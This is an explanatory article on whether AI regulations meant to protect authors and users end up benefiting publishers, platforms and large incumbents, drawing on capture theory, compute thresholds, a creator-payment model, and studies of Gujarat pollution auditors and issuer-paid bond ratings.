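# Whether AI rules meant to protect individuals end up captured by intermediaries

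## What it means for a protective rule to be captured

Governments write many rules to protect individuals, such as copyright for authors and data protection for internet users. Scholars have argued since at least the 1950s about how often such rules end up serving companies instead, an outcome usually called regulatory capture. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Critics expect publishers to keep much of what AI companies pay for books, and the largest AI companies to benefit from safety rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

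Suppose a law requires AI companies to pay authors $100 for each book copied to train a model. One author signed a publishing contract ten years earlier that gives the publisher 70% of any income from new uses of the work, so the publisher keeps $70 and the author gets $30. The author is better off than before, but the publisher gets more than twice as much from a law meant to protect authors. Authors and publishers had to divide real money in this way after Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, settled a lawsuit over books.

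The author here is one of the *protected individuals*, the people lawmakers wrote the rule to help. The publisher is an *intermediary*, an organisation that stands between a rule and those people. Collecting societies, which gather royalties for many rights owners, are also intermediaries. So are auditors and law firms, and GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* lists both among the businesses that profit as regulation grows more complex. An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market when a rule arrives. A *platform* is an online service, such as a search engine or a social network, through which other people's work reaches an audience. One company can hold several of these roles. A search engine is an incumbent in its own market, and it is also an intermediary when people must ask it to take down results about them.

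### Influence, costs and contracts

People use the word capture for at least three things, and only one of them requires anybody to lean on a lawmaker.

*Regulatory capture*, in the strict sense, is an interest group's use of its influence to make a rule or regulator serve the group instead of the public. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, gives the standard broad definition, in which policy shifts away from the public interest and toward a regulated industry. That definition doesn't specify who caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require that it come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. The accuser should also show that the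 industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with AI policy experts, uses a definition with the same structure. Capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced that outcome. If a legislature writes a rule that happens to suit the largest AI companies, and those companies did not influence it, the result may be bad policy but it is not capture. Nor is it capture when companies lobby hard and the public benefits from the result.

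Companies can capture a rule by making it stricter or weaker. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI consider only the first case, in which incumbents back strict rules such as licensing to keep newcomers out. That idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation. But a company also captures a rule when it persuades a legislature to pass a weak one at the public's expense, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One plausible example they give is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised.

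A *compliance-cost advantage* is the edge a large firm gains over smaller ones when a rule costs every firm about the same to obey. Suppose every AI developer must buy a $1 million audit each year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue and 20% for a start-up with $5 million. The large company gains this advantage even if it fought the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed something similar in 1992 about American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms that had already paid to comply no longer pressed for changes, presumably because the capital cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss, who quote the passage, object that a rule can also survive through inertia, because the American system makes any law hard to change, or because the public likes it. These other explanations cast doubt on whether the rule was captured, but not on the cost advantage,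 which a researcher could check from the firms' accounts.

In a *rights transfer*, an individual signs over a legal right to an intermediary, which then collects most of its value, as happened to the author with the $30. The individual may sign years before the law that makes the right valuable is passed, when nobody is lobbying. To show that this happened, a researcher needs the contract and the record of who received the money.

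So the three charges need different evidence and different remedies. A charge of capture is about what caused a rule, and a rule that suits publishers reads the same whether they drafted it or were just lucky. The other two charges are about what a rule does once it exists. Tighter limits on lobbying would not help the author, whose problem is a contract clause, but a ban on signing away the author's share might. The mechanisms can also combine, because a publisher that knows what its contracts say has every reason to lobby for a new authors' right.

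Many writers do not distinguish between these things. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article against technology-specific legislation, treats the influence of large technology firms and the entrenchment of incumbents as parts of a single problem. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader idea of capture. It lists 27 mechanisms, including sponsoring events, hyping products and disregarding existing law, and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article separately. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Their list is a useful catalogue of corporate conduct, but a firm that breaks copyright law has not captured that law in the strict sense.

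### Two tests

Whether a rule was worth having depends less on the mechanism than on whether the protected individuals gained, compared with having no rule, and who took most of the benefit.

An author does not necessarily lose when the publisher takes most of the money. The table shows four different outcomes for an invented author, all starting from the same $100 payment.

| | Author takes most of the $100 | Publisher takes most of the $100 |
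|---|---|---|
| Author better off than with no rule | Author gets $70 and publisher $30. Nothing else changes. Author gains $70. | Author gets $30 and publisher $70. Nothing else changes. Author gains $30. |
| Author no better off than with no rule | Author gets $70, but a platform that resents the new charge stops listing the book, which costs the author $80 in royalties. Author loses $10. | Author gets $30, but the publisher offers $30 less for the author's next book. Author gains nothing. |

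In the top right-hand ending, which is easy to overlook, an intermediary has taken most of the money, but repealing the rule would still make the author poorer. In both bottom endings, the author receives a cheque but is no better off overall, so a list of payments alone cannot show whether the author gained.

Carpenter and Moss make a similar distinction for society as a whole. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the net benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. They classify capture by how the public fares, not by the regulator's motive, so a regulation made wholly to serve an industry can still count as weak capture.

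"Better than no rule" is a lenient standard. If a company persuades a legislature to replace a strong safety rule with a token one, the token rule may still pass this test because the public may be slightly better off than with no rule at all. The test doesn't count the loss of the stronger rule. It also leaves out effects on anyone other than the protected individuals. A payment law could help authors but cost readers more than the authors gained.

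### Compute thresholds and two kinds of licence

Many AI rules apply only above a *compute threshold*, a legally set amount of compute above which a model or its developer has extra duties. *Compute* here means the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission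 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), and the Commission can change the threshold. The EU's count includes later steps such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for particular tasks, whereas most published estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage.

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Training at this scale also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small companies and university laboratories. This matters for the argument about compliance costs, since a start-up below the threshold has none. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have the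 same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months, and many enhancements after training have the same effect as increasing it fivefold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that such thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to pick out companies for closer scrutiny.

Lawmakers decide separately what a developer above the line must do. California's SB 53 requires disclosure from *frontier developers*, the companies that train models above the state's line. All of them must report safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also adopt and publish written safety frameworks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some proposals for international AI agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these proposals, distinguishes lines above which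 training is banned from lines above which it needs a licence or monitoring. The proposed bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range.

The licence in such a scheme is an *operating licence*, which a firm must get from a government before it may develop or release a product or do a kind of work. A 2024 American bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers of the highest-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release. A *copyright licence* is permission from a rights owner to use a work, usually for a fee. A firm that is refused an operating licence is shut out of the whole activity, whereas an author who refuses a copyright licence only stops it from using one book. Incumbents may shape the conditions of an operating licence, or the conditions may be too expensive for newcomers to meet.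 The main worry with a copyright licence is rights transfer, because the publisher may own the rights and so sign the deal and collect the fee.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model can show that a result follows from its assumptions, for instance that a fixed cost drives out small firms under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Carpenter and Moss partly blame the habit of seeing capture nearly everywhere on simple models in which incumbents almost inevitably captured their regulators.

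Experiments and before-and-after studies are the best evidence on whether protected individuals gained, because they try to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Some are *natural experiments*, which treat a change in law as if an experimenter had assigned it. But even a very good estimate of who won and who lost is not evidence of motive. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and they called the rules a predatory device. Carpenter and Moss cite this as a vast inference from a correlation. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a later chapter of their book, lists innocent reasons why decisions might match an industry's wishes. For example, the public and the industry may want the same thing, or the regulator may have rational grounds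 for giving some firms' circumstances more weight.

Case histories give better evidence of motive, but people who use them can rely too heavily on a single document. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because he expected the commission to become friendlier to railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that capture occurred.

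Payment records are the most direct evidence of who took most of the money. They leave out side effects, such as a smaller offer for the author's next book, and cannot show whether the parties would have made a deal without the law.

The main sources on influence itself are interviews, lobbying disclosures and internal documents. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. Their interviewees, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, could describe what companies were attempting. It is much harder to establish whether a clause would have read differently without the lobbying, and a disclosure form that lists money spent does not help.

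Few cases meet the full standard for strict capture. Carpenter and Moss say the closest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business, but even there they find proof of deliberate industry action hard to establish. They accept that this standard may miss some real cases, and prefer that error to the more common one of finding capture wherever a company has done well.

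## Economic models of who gains from regulation

In some economic models of regulation, companies nearly always capture their regulators. In others, politicians split the gains between companies and the public, and in still others, large firms gain without influencing anybody. In one recent model, a payment law raises creators' incomes but eliminates most of their sales.

### Small groups and large ones

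Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups with a little at stake. For example, American limits on imported oil in the 1960s raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year, according to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Spread over about 200 million Americans, that was roughly $25 each a year, too little to give most people a reason to follow oil legislation, while a large refiner had millions at stake.

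Small groups also find it easier to make everyone contribute. A successful campaign benefits even the members who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Five refiners can see which of them isn't contributing, which fifty million motorists can't do.

A 2021 essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, recounts that Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers usually beat consumers. Stigler was more cautious about the theory behind it than his reputation suggests. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and that nobody had tested the idea that lobbying groups hold together by selling their members useful services.

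Olson's argument suggests that authors and internet users will usually have less influence than publishers and platforms. It doesn't predict which side will win when two concentrated industries oppose each other, as publishers and AI companies do over training data, but it still gives reason to expect that neither authors nor readers will have much say.

### What an industry wants from a government

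Stigler listed four things an industry might seek from the government: money, barriers against new rivals, help in fixing prices, and policies that hurt substitutes or help complementary products. Butter producers, for instance, would like it to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

Stigler thought barriers to competitors were usually worth more to an industry than cash subsidies. He estimated that import quotas cost consumers $5 billion and that oil refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to refining. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while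 the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler's reasoning underlies the suspicion that large AI companies would welcome operating licences.

In Stigler's account, an industry offers politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for these favours. A politician who refuses ten industries makes determined opponents of all ten and wins few supporters, because most voters never learn how the refusals protected them.

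Stigler's statistical tests gave mixed results. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads faced less competition from trucking, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. But good roads are also a public-interest reason to allow heavy trucks, so the result doesn't show that private interests alone explain the limits. Stigler also tried to predict when states would begin requiring licences for barbers, dentists and nine other occupations. He conceded that the results were "not robust", and more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant.

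### Why regulators split the gains

In his best-known sentence, Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In 1976 his colleague Sam Peltzman published a more general model in which a politician wants support from both the industry and its customers, and so gives neither side everything it wants.

A small invented market shows why. Each unit costs $20 to supply, and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. Competition would push the price down to $20 and leave no profit. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600. If a regulator cuts the price to $59, the industry still makes $1,599, but customers save about $40. So a politician who values customers' support at all will hold the price below $60. Raising the price from $20 to $21 gives the industry $79 and costs customers about $80, which is attractive to a politician who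 gets more support per dollar from the industry. If a dollar for the industry wins twice as much support as a dollar for customers, the politician's best price is about $47. The industry then makes about $1,420, or 89% of the monopoly profit.

Regulation can help or hurt customers, depending on the market they had before. In this case, the regulated price of $47 is lower than the $60 they paid under a monopoly but higher than the $20 they paid under competition. The industry's influence is the same in both cases, so evidence of influence is not enough to determine whether a rule left the public better off.

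### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians rarely defend a law by pointing to the profits it will bring an industry. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of coalition that gives them a more respectable argument. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which politicians could cite in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because closing the legal shops for a day brought them business. The two groups didn't have to meet or even approve of each other.

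A ban that enriches bootleggers may still reduce drinking, so finding a bootlegger among a law's supporters is not enough to discredit it, though people often use Yandle's phrase that way. The details on which the two groups' interests differ are more useful evidence. Both groups favour closing shops on Sundays, but only the Baptists would want the police to raid illegal sellers. A law that closes the shops but provides no money for raids strengthens the suspicion that bootleggers influenced it, though a shortage of police money could also explain the omission.

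### Illustration: a fixed cost of $5 million

A firm can also gain from a rule that it did nothing to bring about. Suppose a safety rule costs every firm $5 million a year, and each firm's profit before that cost is 15% of revenue. A firm with $50 million in revenue would lose two-thirds of its $7.5 million profit, while a firm with $50 billion in revenue would lose less than a thousandth of its $7.5 billion profit.

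The large firm is still $5 million poorer. It gains overall only if the rule drives out rivals and it wins enough of their customers. At the same profit margin, it would need about $33 million in extra sales, or two-thirds of the small firm's sales. If ten such firms closed, it would need only a fifteenth of their combined sales. So lower compliance costs than rivals don't guarantee that an incumbent gains from a rule, and an incumbent with few small rivals to displace may reasonably oppose it.

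In later work Peltzman accepted that some rules may do good on balance and still have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

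The advantage disappears if the cost rises in proportion to revenue. A law that exempts small firms gives them the advantage instead, but a growing firm must then pay the full $5 million as soon as it exceeds the size limit.

### When an intermediary checks compliance

Olson, Stigler and Peltzman mainly considered regulators, companies and voters. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add an intermediary between the regulator and the company it regulates (the "target"). This intermediary might be an auditor, a certifier or a credit-rating agency. Regulators rely on intermediaries for expertise, staff, access or credibility that the regulators themselves lack.

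Abbott and colleagues define capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do, as one party dominating another so that the second cannot do its regulatory job freely. In the classical case, the target dominates the regulator. But the target may find it easier to dominate the intermediary, especially if it chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that fails too many audited firms may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The same worry applies to independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private auditors that would check frontier developers' safety practices under proposed US federal law.

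An intermediary can also dominate the regulator. Auditors and lawyers often know better than officials how a rule works in practice, and they can recommend changes that increase demand for their services. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs less, and they urge regulators to write rules that an auditor can check on paper. The regulator may instead dominate the intermediary. That can stop an auditor from siding with its clients, but a regulator can also appoint a docile auditor to appear to be taking action.

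Adding an intermediary does not always make capture more likely. If the regulator and the auditor watch each other, a company has to win over both. The risk of capture depends largely on who pays whom and who can dismiss whom.

Publishers and collecting societies fit this model badly because they usually have no part in making companies comply. How much they keep depends on their contracts with creators.

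### Illustration: a right worth 100

Suppose a new law gives the creator of a book a right that AI companies will pay 100 for. The creator has a fifth of the bargaining power with the publisher, and so gets a fifth of whatever they bargain over. If the creator can sign the right away, the creator gets 20 and the publisher gets 80. If the creator already signed over all future rights in an older contract, the creator gets nothing.

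Suppose the law instead requires AI companies to pay half of the money directly to the creator, and bans any contract that signs this half away. The creator gets 50 plus a fifth of the remaining 50, or 60 in total. But the creator and publisher also bargain over the advance, the sum the publisher pays up front. If the publisher offers an advance that is 40 lower, the creator's gain falls back to 20.

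| | Creator's income from the right | Change in advance | Creator's gain | Publisher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator can sign the whole right away | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Half goes directly to creator; advance already settled | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Half goes directly to creator; publisher cuts advance freely | 60 | −40 | 20 | 80 |
| Half goes directly to creator; advance was only 15 | 60 | −15 | 45 | 55 |

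Suppose the right is worth *R*, the creator's share of bargaining power is *b*, and the law protects a fraction *m* of that value. The creator's income then rises from *bR* to *mR* + *b*(1 − *m*)*R*. Cutting the advance by (1 − *b*)*mR* cancels this increase.

A publisher can't recover a direct payment from an author who has already received an advance, nor can it cut an advance below zero. Direct payment therefore most helps writers whose books already exist and those who command small advances. Competition among publishers or collectively agreed minimum terms could protect other writers by raising their bargaining power. In a related argument, Cory Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin expect new rights alone to do little for creators in markets with only a few powerful buyers.

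### When payment for training data reduces creators' sales

A company that has to pay creators may also change its prices. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' work and the output of an AI system trained on it.

Two creators offer work on a platform, and one makes better work. They sit at opposite ends of a line, and consumers' tastes are spread evenly along it. Consumers get less out of a creator's work the further they are from that creator on the line. AI output matches every taste exactly, and its quality depends on the work used to train it. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI output. Each creator has a fixed cost of staying on the platform. A creator who can't cover it leaves, and their work is no longer available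 as training data.

Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. Without compensation, creators must allow training as a condition of selling on the platform, and they earn only a share of their own sales. With compensation, creators can opt out of training, and the platform pays those who contribute a share of its AI revenue, divided equally among them. The percentage of AI revenue it shares is the same as the percentage creators earn on their own sales.

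If the platform does not have to share its AI revenue with creators, the weaker creator's only income is from sales. The platform needs that creator's data for its AI, so it keeps creators' work cheap enough for the weaker creator to break even. Once the platform has to share its AI revenue, that money covers the weaker creator's costs. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work until nobody buys from the weaker creator and still keep the data, while the AI gets no better or cheaper.

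The table applies the model's formulas to values from Luo and colleagues' illustrations. The creators' qualities are 0.7 and 0.4, they receive 30% of revenue, and the AI's quality is zero before it trains on their work. The figures are per 1,000 consumers, in arbitrary money units.

| | Before AI | AI without compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of better creator's work | 425 | 349 | 75 |
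| Buyers of weaker creator's work | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers of AI output | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income after costs | 26 | 28 | 81 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 5 | 0 | 71 |
| Platform's profit | 106 | 429 | 389 |
| Consumer surplus | 98 | 62 | 3 |

Consumer surplus, the value consumers get beyond what they pay, nearly vanishes with compensation because most people now buy AI output and the platform charges them the full amount it is worth to them. In this example, compensation raises the two creators' combined income by about 125. Consumers lose 59 and the platform loses 40, and the remaining 26 comes from selling people output that suits them better.

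The difference between the regimes grows as AI improves. Without compensation, the platform raises the AI price but keeps the price of creators' work the same, so their sales stay steady. With compensation, the better creator's sales also shrink, until AI serves the whole market. Payments to both creators keep rising.

These outcomes can occur without capture. At these values, the platform makes less profit with compensation and would have reason to fight the law. It would choose to pay creators compensation only if their fixed costs were so high that keeping them on the platform through sales alone would mean selling their work at very low prices.

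The result depends heavily on creators' power to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues have in mind cases where a copyright licence expires or creators stop supplying new work. But a company that has already trained a model on a novel may have little to lose if the novelist withdraws it. The company would then have no reason to protect the novelist's sales, with or without a payment law, and the extra displacement under the law would probably disappear.

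The model also assumes that the platform's AI earns nothing without creators' data and that the platform sets the price of their work. Neither assumption fits a general AI company and an independent bookshop very well. Both creators must be able to sell their work before AI arrives, which rules out very large differences in quality. AI output must also be easy to produce. At the values in the table, the weaker creator wins back some buyers once a consumer's prompting effort exceeds about 0.36, compared with an AI quality of 0.55. Equal sharing matters because if payment depended on how much each creator's data improved the AI, a displaced creator might earn too little to stay.

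The model also assumes that AI payments go straight to the creators. Suppose a publisher instead keeps four-fifths of each creator's payment, as in the first row of the bargaining table, and nothing else changes. The weaker creator still gains, ending with about 10 instead of 0. But the better creator ends with about 20, less than the 28 they earned with no compensation, because their fifth of the AI payment doesn't make up for their lost sales.

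### Replies to capture theory

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising account, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. Four decades later, Moss and Carpenter, in their book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, still found little credible evidence of capture so severe that the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect such cases are quite rare.

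One of their examples is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Scholars commonly attributed it to established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

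In the political scientist Nolan McCarty's model of complicated industries, regulators may have to rely on companies for information. Their decisions can then favour those companies even when the regulators are trying to serve the public. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

Moss and Carpenter also argue that courts, the press, public comment periods, independent experts and officials assigned to challenge an agency's plans can help governments limit capture. They favor repairing a captured rule over repealing it if its remaining benefits exceed its costs. A rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 is still worth having if capture destroys 30 of those benefits, but not if it destroys 70.

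Their case against the strong version of capture theory is convincing, but their suspicion that severe capture is rare is harder to assess. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that there is no accepted unit for measuring capture, so it is not clear what to count.

In Stigler's theory, incumbents sometimes lose. Small firms have votes and political friends, so regulators tend to give them more than their market share would bring. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Organised customers can also resist. Livestock farmers are veterinarians' main customers, and states with more livestock per rural resident were slower to require veterinarians to be licensed. Stigler treated rules that hurt an industry overall, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions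 that the same theory could explain. That makes the theory more flexible but harder to prove wrong, unless a researcher measures each side's political strength before seeing who won.

### Observations that separate the mechanisms

Any of the three mechanisms could explain why a large company's profits rise after a new law. To tell which one is responsible, a researcher needs observations that would differ between them.

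| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | After companies intervene, drafts move toward their requests and away from a public aim that lawmakers had already stated | The companies opposed the clause, or independent advocates for the public wanted it as much as they did |
| Compliance-cost advantage | Small firms just above an exemption line do worse than similar firms just below it, even if large firms opposed the rule | Compliance costs rise in proportion to revenue, or small firms keep their customers |
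| Rights transfer | Under the same law, authors who kept their rights receive much more than authors who signed them away | Authors with the two kinds of contract receive similar amounts |

Timing also helps show whether a company captured a law. A company that fought the law and defends it years later probably did not capture the original version, though it may since have found that the law keeps rivals out and begun lobbying to preserve it. For direct payments to authors, a researcher also has to compare advances agreed before and after the law.

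## Studies of licensing and paid auditors before AI

Auditors have a reason to go easy on clients who can dismiss them, and licences that keep newcomers out can raise prices. Economists have measured how much harm these problems do in businesses including dyeing cloth and delivering babies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paid auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

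The court anticipated the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates with the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while the engineers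 found 19% there.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. For the chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

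Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

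The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. It threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases when the regulator's inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore risked the most from an honest audit.

The effect of each change is much harder to establish, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. The sample was too small to test them separately. They have some evidence on the bonuses, since reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began. But no group of plants had the other changes without the bonuses. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at ordinary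 plants after the engineers had re-checked another of their clients.

The researchers could rule out that better auditors had signed up for the new system, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year and reported more pollution under the new one. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient to future clients.

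The first test is whether the protected individuals gained, and the people living near these plants probably did. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but call these figures far from definitive. Residents also seem to have gained more than the auditors, whose fees rose by about 21,000 rupees while honest work raised their costs by about 26,000.

The experiment lasted only two years, and most of the plants were small or medium-sized textile factories. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Some auditors also kept misreporting under the new system. Audits reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in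 the re-checks.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015. By 2019 it still had not introduced on-site re-checks, possibly because of a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but kept their old rules. India issued national audit rules in 2025, and accounts of them differ. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes random assignment, while Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines.

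### Bond ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1936 an American regulator barred banks from holding bonds rated below "investment grade". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings in its own rules and recognised only three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to Carrier Management (2013). These rules protect investors and, less directly, bank customers.

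Investors originally paid for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, before and after S&P's change. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

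A general improvement in bond quality can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings also rose only where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer or where the issuer badly needed a better grade. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

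But higher ratings may also be more accurate, because issuers who pay an agency may give it more private information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and faster at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits for the issuers. Jiang and colleagues have good evidence that the payer influences the rating, and issuers gained cheaper borrowing, but Bonsall's results leave it unclear whether investors were worse off in the 1970s.

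Later evidence is less reassuring. Credit rating agencies were most optimistic about the kinds of bond that earned them the most, according to a summary by the Review of Finance. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which includes bundles of mortgages, as from corporate bonds. Many highly rated mortgage bonds defaulted in 2007 and 2008. *Do rating agencies benefit*, a study of a change in the rating scale for municipal bonds, found that Moody's and Fitch earned larger fees and gained market share after giving their clients better ratings.

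After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the SEC to punish them, but issuers could still choose and pay the agencies that rated them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012, before and after the law, and found no sign that they became more accurate. The odds of a rating below investment grade rose by 19%, after adjusting for companies' finances and the economy. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the law and by 0.65% afterwards.

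Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency risks a lawsuit if a highly rated company defaults, but nobody sues when a poorly rated company survives. Agencies can therefore protect themselves by giving every company a lower rating, which makes their ratings less informative. The effects were stronger in industries where Moody's and S&P faced little competition from Fitch and had more reputation to protect.

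The study is limited to corporate bonds and doesn't cover the mortgage products that caused the crisis. The study period includes a deep recession, though the results held up in several checks for the recession's effects. Dimitrov and colleagues also count a low rating as a "false warning" if the company doesn't default within a year. That is a harsh standard, since most companies rated below investment grade get through any given year without defaulting.

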